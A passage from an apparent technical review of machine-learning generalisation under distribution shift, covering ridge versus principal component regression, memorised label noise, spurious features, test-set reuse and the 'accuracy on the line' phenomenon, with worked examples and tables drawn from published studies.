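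Tang and colleagues compare it with ridge regression, in a case where the number of minor directions is about √n, each with a training variance of about 1/√n. In deployment, every direction has variance 1. There are fewer coefficients than examples here, so the model doesn't have to interpolate, but some noise still enters the minor coefficients. If the ridge penalty is q times the sum of squared coefficients, the two main sources of error in deployment are roughly

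noise in the minor directions: σ² n / (√n + q)²

shrinkage of the signal: (q / (n + q))² × (squared length of the true coefficients)

Raising q reduces the first and increases the second. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 5 major directions with variance 1, and 100 minor directions with variance 0.01. If σ² and the squared length of the true coefficients are both 1, the approximate errors, beyond the noise in new labels, are:

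| Method | Squared error on P | Squared error in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| Ridge, q = 100 | 0.003 | 0.25 |
| Ridge, q = 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Ridge, q = 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Principal component regression | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Developers who tuned the penalty on held-out data from P would choose a penalty of 100 over one of 1,000, which would make their error in deployment about 15 times as large.

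Even with the best penalty, which grows as n^(3/4), the error of ridge regression shrinks only as 1/√n, while the error of principal component regression shrinks as 1/n. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data with ridge regression but only twice as much with principal component regression. In simulations, the error fell as n^(−0.48) with the best ridge penalty and as n^(−0.99) with principal component regression.

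This advantage depends on the signal lying in the major directions. If the label depended on a direction in which the training inputs barely vary, principal component regression would discard that direction. The method also needs a clear gap between the major and minor variances, since otherwise it may pick the wrong directions.

### Networks that memorise wrong labels

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that memorising wrong labels can reverse this relation.

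Their first experiment used coloured handwritten digits. Networks of different widths learned whether a digit was less than 5, and all of them fitted their training labels exactly. The colour matched the label in 35% of the images in one training environment, 70% in another and 10% in deployment. When few of the training labels were wrong, the networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. With more wrong labels, the networks with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. (The test labels were always clean.)

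The second experiment used satellite images of five kinds of object. In 90% of the training images, the kind of object went with a particular region of the world. The deployment images were taken later and did not follow this artificial pairing. Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks, varying their architecture, width, learning rate and regularisation:

| Training labels | Did the networks fit them all? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
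|---|---|---|
| No added noise | Yes | Positive |
| 50% label noise | Yes | Negative |
| 50% label noise | No | Positive, but weaker than without noise |

Among the networks that memorised the noise, the one with the highest ID accuracy would tend to be one of the worst for deployment. Without the pairing of objects and regions, ID and OOD accuracy were almost unrelated under label noise, so the reversal required a spurious feature as well as noise. The experiment used an extreme noise level of 50%, and it does not completely isolate the effect of interpolation because the networks in the last row included narrower, more strongly regularised and early-stopped ones.

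### When a shift turns memorised noise into errors

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a theorem about linear classifiers, which choose between two classes by the sign of a score, the weighted sum of the features. The true label depends on a few signal features. The remaining, irrelevant features are nuisance features, and the shift adds a random amount to each of these without changing the signal features. The theorem has three conditions:

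- The classifier uses m nuisance features, with weights between τ and M in size. It therefore depends at least slightly on each of them.
- On average, the shift pushes the score towards the wrong class. The number γ measures how strongly it does so per unit of weight.
- The scores are small enough for this push to reverse them. If C is the largest positive score, it must be at most τγm.

If the random part of the shift in each feature has a spread of at most s, the probability that a case with a positive score gets the opposite prediction after the shift is at least

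1 − exp( −m (τγ − C/m)² / (2s²M²) )

For example, suppose every nuisance weight has magnitude 0.1, with γ = 0.25, s = 0.5 and C = 1. If the classifier uses 50 nuisance features, the average push is 0.1 × 0.25 × 50 = 1.25, and the theorem guarantees that at least 22% of these predictions change. With 100 features, the average push is 2.5 and the guarantee rises to 99%. The guarantee rises because the average push grows in proportion to m, while its random variation grows only as √m.

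Label noise can create the nuisance weights, even though it does not appear in the formula. Signal features cannot explain a wrong label, so a classifier must use other features to fit it. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of noise, a minimum-norm interpolator has at least one sizeable nuisance weight.

In an experiment testing the theory, the data had 1 signal feature and 299 nuisance features. With 20% of the training labels flipped, more training data raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. With clean labels, more data improved both. The regression bounds in the table above follow the noisy-label pattern, since going from 100 to 400 examples helps on P but hurts after the shift.

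But the theorem's second condition is hard to meet. For this test, Sanyal and colleagues inspected each trained classifier and moved every nuisance feature against the sign of its weight. A natural shift would not be chosen using the weights. If the 100 features in the example moved by the same average amounts in random directions, their effects on the score would mostly cancel, and a case with a score of 1 would change class only about 4% of the time. As the researchers turned the shift away from the worst direction, the usual positive relation gradually returned.

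The satellite experiment is more realistic because nobody chose its shift to target the networks' weights. Regression can also fail without a targeted shift, as the sensor example shows, but only if the minor directions vary much more than they did in training.

### Larger models and spurious features

A model can also memorise correctly labelled examples. In the Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear on water, so a network can classify most training images by their background and memorise the exceptions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested whether larger models are more likely to do this.

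They weighted the training loss so that every group, such as waterbirds on land, counted equally. For the CelebA portraits they trained networks of increasing width. For Waterbirds they used a classifier on top of a fixed image network, varying its size from 1 to 10,000 random features. They also simulated data with the same structure. The error rates on the worst group were:

| Data | Best small model | Large models that fit every training example |
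|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% |

Average accuracy improved with size in all three cases, so a developer who checked only the average would have chosen a large model.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the solution that requires the least memorisation. Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, and a spurious feature agrees with the label in 90% of them. A model that follows this feature must memorise the other 300. The core features, which determine how well a model can do in every group, are noisy. The best rule based on them is wrong about 16% of the time, so a model that uses it must memorise about 480 examples, more than if it followed the spurious feature. If the spurious feature agreed with the label only half the time, following it would mean memorising 1,500 examples,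 more than using the core features would require. In the simulations with such balanced groups, larger models did better on the worst group than smaller ones.

A version of this can be proved for linear classifiers that can memorise training examples using many extra noise features. When the spurious feature is reliable enough and exceptions are rare enough, the classifier's error on the worst group is at least two thirds. Under similar conditions, a small model without the extra features, trained with group weights, has a worst-group error below one quarter.

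A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so group weights force it to learn a rule that works for them too. The weights have little effect on a model that fits every example. Without weighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group. The experiments therefore show that weighting works less well in larger models, not that a larger network is always worse than a smaller one when both are trained without weighting.

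### When more parameters help

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*. They analysed networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output layer. Without a ridge penalty, and with inputs of the same overall size in training and deployment, adding hidden units beyond the interpolation threshold never increases the error in deployment. In a hard shift, where deployment inputs vary relatively more in directions where training inputs varied little, adding units also never widens the gap between that error and the error on P.

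In the regression bound, the damage from a shift in the minor directions is B · n/R_k, so a larger R_k can compensate for a larger B. According to *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, a benignly overfitted model can tolerate minor variances that grow by a factor of up to about R_k/n. Extra parameters give no such protection against shifts in the major directions. If the major variances rise tenfold in the example with 100 training points, the first term of the bound rises from 0.05σ² to 0.5σ², however many minor directions there are.

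The theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues contains no spurious feature. The true coefficients are random and favour no direction, and the relation between input and label is the same in training and deployment. This relation changes in Sagawa and colleagues' simulation, where a spurious feature indicates the right label 90% of the time in training but always indicates the wrong one on the worst group. Spreading the noise over more parameters cannot correct a model that has learned the wrong relation.

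Waterbirds is a less clear-cut case because the bird in a photograph determines the right label, whatever the background. The relation between image and label could therefore stay the same, as covariate shift requires. But the classifier receives only features from a fixed image network, and these may represent the background more clearly than the bird.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Adding parameters helps when the main problem is fitted noise in rarely used directions, but it can do harm when it lets a model memorise the only examples that contradict a spurious feature. Both problems may occur at once in a large network trained on real data.

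### Penalties can also increase reliance on spurious features

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies ordinary unweighted training. In its model, the label depends on a core feature, and a spurious feature is correlated with the core one but adds no information about the label. With no penalty and at least as many examples as coefficients, least squares does not rely on the spurious feature on average, but with a ridge penalty, it does.

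Suppose the label equals the core feature, both features have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. With plenty of data and no penalty, the coefficients are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one. A ridge penalty equivalent to adding 0.5 to each feature's variance changes them to about 0.53 and 0.25. The penalty shrinks the core coefficient, and the spurious feature then helps predict the part of the label that the core feature no longer explains. Splitting the weight between two features also keeps the sum of squared coefficients small.

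The effect is stronger if the spurious feature has a larger variance, because even a small coefficient on it then moves the prediction a lot. If its variance is 4 instead of 1, a change of one standard deviation in it moves the prediction by 0.38 instead of 0.25. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that models prefer "simple" features. For inputs with many dimensions, Bombari and Mondelli link simplicity to the largest variance of the spurious feature in any direction.

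They also prove that the penalty with the lowest error on P lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. Tuning the penalty on held-out data from P therefore produces a model that relies on this feature to some extent. This is reasonable for predictions on P, where the correlation holds, but harmful once the correlation breaks.

Bombari and Mondelli show that a model with many random features behaves like linear regression with a ridge penalty, even when training includes no explicit penalty. The strength of this implied penalty depends on the number of parameters. The minor directions that store noise harmlessly can therefore also push a model towards a spurious feature.

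### Why training favours easy features

Noise in the core features or a strong penalty can make a spurious feature useful, but networks also rely on spurious features when the core feature predicts every label correctly. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) identified two reasons for this in linear classifiers and found evidence of both in neural networks.

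One reason is that fitting more examples takes larger weights. When the researchers fitted maximum-margin classifiers to handwritten digits and small photographs, the length of the weight vector grew with the number of examples, perhaps because larger samples contain more hard cases. A classifier can save on weight by using the spurious feature for the majority of examples and the core features for the few exceptions. Let r be the length of the weight vector needed to fit only the exceptions with the core features, divided by the length needed to fit all the examples that way. If the spurious feature takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier is at least

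1 − 2√r

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers the score of a majority example by at least 1.2. The training examples nearest the boundary have a score of 1, so the reversal makes the classifier misclassify those in the majority.

The other reason is that gradient descent learns the spurious correlation early and unlearns it slowly. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature equals it 90% of the time. The first step increases the core and spurious weights in the ratio 1 to 0.8, because the 10% of exceptions cancel only part of the effect of the other 90%. The maximum-margin classifier for these data ignores the spurious feature, but training approaches it slowly. Under an exponential loss, the spurious weight levels off at about 1.1, while the core weight grows only as the logarithm of the training time.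 Halving the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight therefore requires squaring the training time, for example from 10,000 steps to 100 million.

To test this second mechanism in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two versions of each dataset with the same distinct images. In one, the spurious feature matched the label in half the images. In the other, they duplicated the matching images until these outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates do not change which classifier has the largest margin, yet networks trained on the second version relied more on the spurious feature.

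### Early stopping and other remedies

Early stopping works well against wrong labels, because networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) measured this in simple fully connected networks. After five passes through the data, the networks predicted the true label for 96.3% of the mislabelled examples with 20% label noise, and for 82.8% with 80% noise. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth passes. By pass 200, the networks had memorised at least 96% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen.

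In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 also had lower final accuracy the more labels were wrong. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) discourages memorisation directly by penalising a network if an extra output layer can predict random labels from its internal features. On ImageNet with 10% label noise, the penalty that gave the highest test accuracy reduced the fit to wrong labels but kept the fit to correct ones high.

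These three experiments measured accuracy without a distribution shift. Sanyal and colleagues' results on satellite images are more direct evidence that avoiding interpolation also helps after a shift, because avoiding it restored the positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy. In their linear experiment, stronger regularisation raised both accuracies, but under label noise more training data still lowered OOD accuracy at every regularisation strength they tried.

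Early stopping works less well against spurious features, because gradient descent learns them early. If training stops before the network memorises the exceptions, the network may already be using the background. In the group DRO experiments described earlier, early stopping helped only when combined with a loss that emphasised the worst group. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that no existing method was designed specifically for training on several environments with noisy labels.

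Discarding majority examples makes the spurious feature less useful. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training images, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the images with weighted examples. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. On the balanced data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors. Like group DRO, balancing the groups this way requires group labels for the training data.

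How much a shift should change the penalty depends on the size of the model. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that models with fewer parameters than examples need a much stronger ridge penalty under hard shifts, as in the ridge example above. In extremely wide models, the best penalty is the same with and without the shift, so developers can tune it on data from P. That result again assumes no spurious feature.

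If some labelled deployment data are available, another option is to fine-tune the interpolating model on them. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, start with the minimum-norm solution for the training data, then choose the model closest to it among all those that fit the deployment examples exactly. The deployment data determine the coefficients in the directions they cover, and the rest come from the training solution.

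Noise in the training labels can also add error at deployment. Suppose there are 1,000 independent, equally strong features, 100 deployment examples and 500 training examples, and the true coefficients, whose squares sum to S, are the same in both distributions. By Kim and colleagues' formulas, starting from a fit to the training data lowers the squared bias from 0.9S to 0.45S but adds about 0.9σ² of variance, where σ² is the noise variance in the training labels. This helps only if σ² is less than about half of S. With 900 training examples, the squared bias falls to 0.09S, but the added variance rises to about 8.2σ² because the training set size is close to the interpolation threshold. Using the training data then helps only if σ² is below about a tenth of S.

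## What tests on newly collected data show

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. Many had used those images both to choose settings and to report results, so the published accuracies might have overstated how well the models would do on new images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets with the same procedures as the originals.

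### New test sets for old benchmarks

For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new images from the same larger collection as the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. They paid online workers to pick out the images that showed the right object, as ImageNet's creators had done, and kept 10,000.

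Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. If P is the distribution of the original test images and P′ that of the new ones, the increase in a model's error has three parts:

new test error − old test error = (risk on P − old test error) + (risk on P′ − risk on P) + (new test error − risk on P′)

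The first bracket is the effect of reusing the old test set, the second is the shift gap, and the third is sampling error, which is too small to explain the drops. With 10,000 test images, sampling error stays within about one percentage point 95% of the time.

For a single model, nobody can separate the effect of reuse from that of the shift, so Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models had benefited from more tuning on the old test images. If reuse were the main cause, they should have lost more accuracy than earlier models, but they lost less:

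| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, old images | Accuracy, new images | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

On each benchmark, the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

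CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 on CIFAR-10 and 1.07 to 1.19 on ImageNet, so a gain of one point on the old images went with a gain of more than one point on the new ones. The ranking of the models also hardly changed. If years of tuning had mainly fitted the models to the old test images, the later gains would have shrunk or disappeared on the new ones. Reusing the old images might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would not show up in this comparison. On CIFAR-10 that amount would have to be small, because the best model lost only 2.9 points.

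That leaves distribution shift as the main cause, although the researchers had tried hard to avoid it. To see how much data cleaning mattered, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test set that differed in selection frequency, the share of workers who picked an image as an example of its class. The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71.

| Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
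|---|---|
| 0.73 | −11.8 |
| 0.85 | −3.2 |
| 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three versions contain correctly labelled images from the same source, but average accuracy varied by 14 points across them. Accuracy varied by about as much among the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet.

The main results come from the first version, whose selection frequencies matched the original ones most closely. Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that noise made this match unreliable. With only about ten workers per image, some poor examples get a high selection frequency by luck. This happens more often among raw Flickr images than among ImageNet images, which had already passed one selection. Two sets with the same measured frequencies can therefore have different true frequencies. After correcting for this, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop remained unexplained.

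### Reusing a test set

The small effect of reuse was surprising because theory allows a much larger one. Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases with yes-or-no labels, and a contestant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and sees only the score of each. The contestant flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote on each case. The majority answers will score about 60% on this test set, although they are no better than chance on new cases.

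*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that significant overfitting from test-set reuse was frequent on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) checked 120 Kaggle competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* and found little of it. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see during the competition, and a private part, which determines the final ranking. Both parts normally come from the same distribution, so comparing their scores tests for overfitting without the distribution shift present in the ImageNet experiment.

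In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores were nearly always close. The most popular competition received 35,247 submissions and showed no noticeable gap between the two scores. Even among the top tenth of submissions, which contestants had probably tuned most, the gaps were typically below one point. Statistical tests often found gaps larger than chance alone would explain, so there was probably some overfitting, but not enough to change the competitions' conclusions.

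Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not properly randomized its data split, and three had a public or private part of only 90 to 209 cases. The fifth had a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from just seven people, so its effective sample size was much smaller. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made the most direct measurement in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models, using eight architectures on each of five benchmarks. For each architecture, they drew 30 random splits of the data and tried 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on each split. They then chose the best combination using either a separate validation set or the test set itself.

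Tuning models on the test set instead of validation data raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language benchmark. For 35 of the 40 pairs of architecture and benchmark, the increase was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When the researchers tuned every model on the test set, the ranking stayed the same on three benchmarks. On the other two, one pair of nearly equal models swapped places. But tuning only one model at a time on the test set would have let the model overtake a rival tuned on validation data in 18 of the 40 architecture-benchmark pairs.

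These experiments chose settings at random. A search that uses earlier test scores to decide what to try next could overfit more, as the contestant with random guesses does. But that contestant combines predictions unrelated to the inputs, while the predictions of real models are much more alike. Recht and colleagues observed that convolutional networks shared many of their errors on CIFAR-10, which leaves fewer chance differences to exploit. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) considers how having many classes may also protect against overfitting. A random guess among many classes is rarely right, so its score reveals less about the labels.

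### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, investigated whether the same regular pattern appears under larger shifts. For each pair of distributions, they followed three steps:

1. Train many models on examples from P, varying the architecture, the settings, the number of examples and the length of training.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out data from P (ID accuracy) and on data from the other distribution (OOD accuracy).
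3. Plot one accuracy against the other, with one point per model, and fit a line.

They used more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, after a transformation explained below:

| Training data | OOD test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected images of the same kind | 0.997 |
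| ImageNet | The new ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, after pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs only | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images with independent random noise in every pixel | 0.44 |

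Where the fit was good, longer training, more data from P or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it. This does not follow from the bounds on the shift gap described earlier, which limit how far ID and OOD accuracy can differ. Those bounds make OOD accuracy predictable only when it must be close to ID accuracy. Here ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy even though the two often differ by ten points or more.

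A straight line through the raw accuracies cannot be right over the whole range. For a model with 40% accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 images, the line fitted above predicts −5% on the new ones. Researchers therefore apply the probit transform Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The transform turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, and its values have no upper or lower limit.

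The CIFAR-10 results also look different on the probit scale. The best model in the earlier table falls from 2.14 to 1.70 and the random-features model from 1.06 to 0.62, so both lose about 0.45. The slope of 1.69 therefore seems to come mainly from the ceiling at 100%, near which a model has little accuracy to lose, and is weak evidence that newer models are more robust. The results still count against test-set reuse as the explanation for the drop, because the most heavily tuned models lose no more than the others.

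Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that produces such a line. Each image has a difficulty τ, each classifier has a skill s, and the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², then

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

On the probit scale, accuracy is a linear function of a classifier's skill on both test sets, so the two accuracies are linearly related. If the new images are harder on average but vary in difficulty as much as the original ones, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on this scale, as happened on CIFAR-10.

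This model assumes that every classifier finds the same images hard. Miller and colleagues derive a line from assumptions about the data instead. Suppose two classes are equally common, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and that inputs are normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. In deployment, μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ becomes γσ. For a linear classifier whose weight vector θ has length 1,

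Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The last term is the deviation from the line. In d dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any weight vector chosen without knowledge of it, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d. For example, if α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = σ = 1 and d = 100,000, a classifier with an ID accuracy of 95% will have an OOD accuracy of 87.5%, to within about 0.1 points with 95% probability.

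The line therefore depends on the shift being unrelated to what the models learned. A shift that reverses a spurious feature fails this condition, because training gives most models some weight on that feature. A shift chosen by someone who knows the models also fails it. Sanyal and colleagues found another exception, in which the relation reversed after networks memorised wrong labels.

The theorem also requires the noise covariance to keep the same shape. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, R² was 0.44, compared with 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

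The clearest failure was on Camelyon17, a tumour detection dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The variation remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

Even where ID accuracy is a good guide to OOD accuracy overall, it may not help in choosing between similar models. Ho, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tested 3,000 versions of the vision transformer, a common type of image network, on eight shifted datasets. The range of ID accuracies averaged 1.39 points, while the range of OOD accuracies averaged 3.80 points and reached 11.85. Such a narrow range of ID accuracies would weaken the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy even if a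 linear relationship held across all models, so this result does not contradict the other experiments. But developers often have to choose among models whose ID accuracies are about this close.

The best model can also depend on the shift. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to gradually add snow and other weather or style changes to pictures. The rankings of more than 40 classifiers changed with the type and severity of the shift.

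### Models trained on broader data

Pretraining on other data can lift a model above the line. This is possible in the theorem because the extra data may contain information about Δ. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet changed the line for wildlife photographs but not for satellite images, although it raised both accuracies in each case. They suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help with wildlife cameras in new places, but help less with satellite images, which are always taken from above.

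The best-known models above the line are image-text models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes, without training on labelled examples for the task. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that their best CLIP model matched an ordinary ResNet-101 on ImageNet, at about 76% accuracy. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60% and the ResNet 25%.

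One explanation is that CLIP's training data cover these cases. The data come from the web, which contains many drawings, so sketches are closer to CLIP's training distribution than to ImageNet's. In 2022, Fang and colleagues compared several possible causes, including the captions, training objective and dataset size, and concluded that the diversity of the training images accounted for most of the robustness. A model they trained on ImageNet photographs with the original captions was no more robust than one trained on ordinary labels.

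CLIP might also have benefited from near-copies of the test images in its training data. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the closest matches from a large web dataset until the rest resembled the test images no more than ImageNet does. Models trained on the remaining images kept most of their advantage. In later work, they removed all drawings, paintings and other renditions, and performance on such images fell considerably. Training on images in the same general style therefore seems to matter more than training on a few near-copies.

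This makes it hard to say what counts as OOD for a model trained on much of the web. CLIP's advantage also varies with the test. On new CIFAR-10 images, the two CLIP models that Miller and colleagues tried were only slightly above the usual line. Networks trained on ImageNet and applied to CIFAR-10 without further training were farther above it. These networks did worse on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the old ones, even though they had trained on neither, which suggests that the new images are harder for current models. People did about equally well on both.

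### Subsets where better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over a whole OOD dataset can hide the harm spurious features do, although accuracy on the line seems to suggest that they rarely do much harm in practice. They trained 1,800 models to tell chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without one. The training images came from four collections, and the OOD images from a fifth.

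Across all 71,433 OOD images, the correlation between the models' ID and OOD accuracies was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total), it was −0.60. The exact figure is uncertain because a more detailed table in the paper gives −0.46, with a standard error of 0.14, for a subset of the same size. The correlation was −0.83 with 50,000 images and about zero with 60,000.

Accuracy on a whole out-of-distribution test set can have a strong positive correlation with in-distribution (ID) accuracy even when the correlation is negative on three quarters of the examples. The smaller part determines the trend if the models differ much more on it. For example, if a 10-point rise in ID accuracy comes with a 2-point fall on 77% of the examples and a 20-point rise on the other 23%, overall accuracy rises by 0.23 × 20 − 0.77 × 2, or about 3 points.

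The selection method, OODSelect, starts with a table recording which models classify which images correctly. Every image gets an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. For a chosen subset size S, gradient descent then minimises

correlation(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ (S − sum of the weights)²

with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term, whose strength is λ, keeps the subset at the chosen size. By the end, nearly all the weights should be close to 0 or 1. The method uses no information about patients or hospitals.

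A search through tens of thousands of images for a subset with a negative correlation can succeed just by fitting the chance errors of particular models. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected images using 60% of the models, chose among the resulting selections with another 20%, and calculated the reported correlations on the remaining 20%. The correlation also stayed negative, though weaker, when the last group contained only types of architecture not used in the selection, which would not happen if the search had only fitted the chance errors of individual models.

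Selecting images for difficulty alone did not reproduce the strongly negative correlation found with OODSelect. When the researchers took the X-rays that the most models got wrong, the correlation was around −0.4 for subsets of 5,000 to 10,000, compared with about −0.98 for OODSelect. It was zero for the smallest subsets, since hardly any model got any of the images right, and +0.84 for subsets of 55,000. Random subsets of 55,000 also gave +0.84, almost the same as the full dataset. Choosing the images least like the training data, as measured by CLIP, did not reproduce the effect on the benchmarks either.

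A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was also more common in the selected X-rays (68%) than in all the OOD images (61%). The share without a finding was almost the same (39% versus 38%), so the subset does not consist mainly of one class.

These controls show that the pattern is real, but not that spurious features cause it. Wrong test labels could have a similar effect. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to give the medically correct answer and be marked wrong. Testing on held-out models does not rule this out, because it would happen with new models too. The comparison with the most misclassified images doesn't rule it out either, because weaker models may often agree with a wrong label by chance.

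The 77% figure is also extreme. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a collection of online comments, about a quarter of a set of wildlife photographs and only 6% of PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs. The result is therefore best read as evidence that an average can hide the opposite trend in a subset. In the X-ray example, choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy would improve the average result for the new hospital but tend to worsen results on most of its images.

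### Tests that leave the spurious feature unchanged

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of the benchmarks themselves in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* A test can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label changes enough to lower the model's accuracy. The paper derives conditions for this and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets it examines still show accuracy on the line, so they are poor tests of reliance on spurious features. This fits the disappointing DomainBed results described earlier.

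Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a collection of X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment. A model can score well on these images by detecting the tube, but it will then miss untreated patients. If a second hospital also takes most of its X-rays after treatment, the model will still do well there, even if the images differ in brightness, equipment and patients, so only a test on untreated patients would reveal the error.

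The researchers recommend prioritizing benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, and not averaging results across datasets. But the absence of a line doesn't by itself make a test useful, since random pixel noise also weakened the line on CIFAR-10, where nobody had reversed a spurious feature. Datasets that do show the line are still informative for developers who expect the same kind of shift in deployment. To test for a particular spurious feature, developers need cases where they know its relation to the label has changed. The researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

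### From one shifted test to another

A model that does well on one OOD test might do well on others because it has learned the task properly. But models with high ID accuracy tend to do better on all tests, which makes OOD results look related even if they have nothing else in common. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the influence of ID accuracy in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*.

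They used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned four OPT language models, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, and three OLMo2 models, with 7 to 32 billion. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from one of two standard datasets, SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on that dataset and seven others at several points during training.

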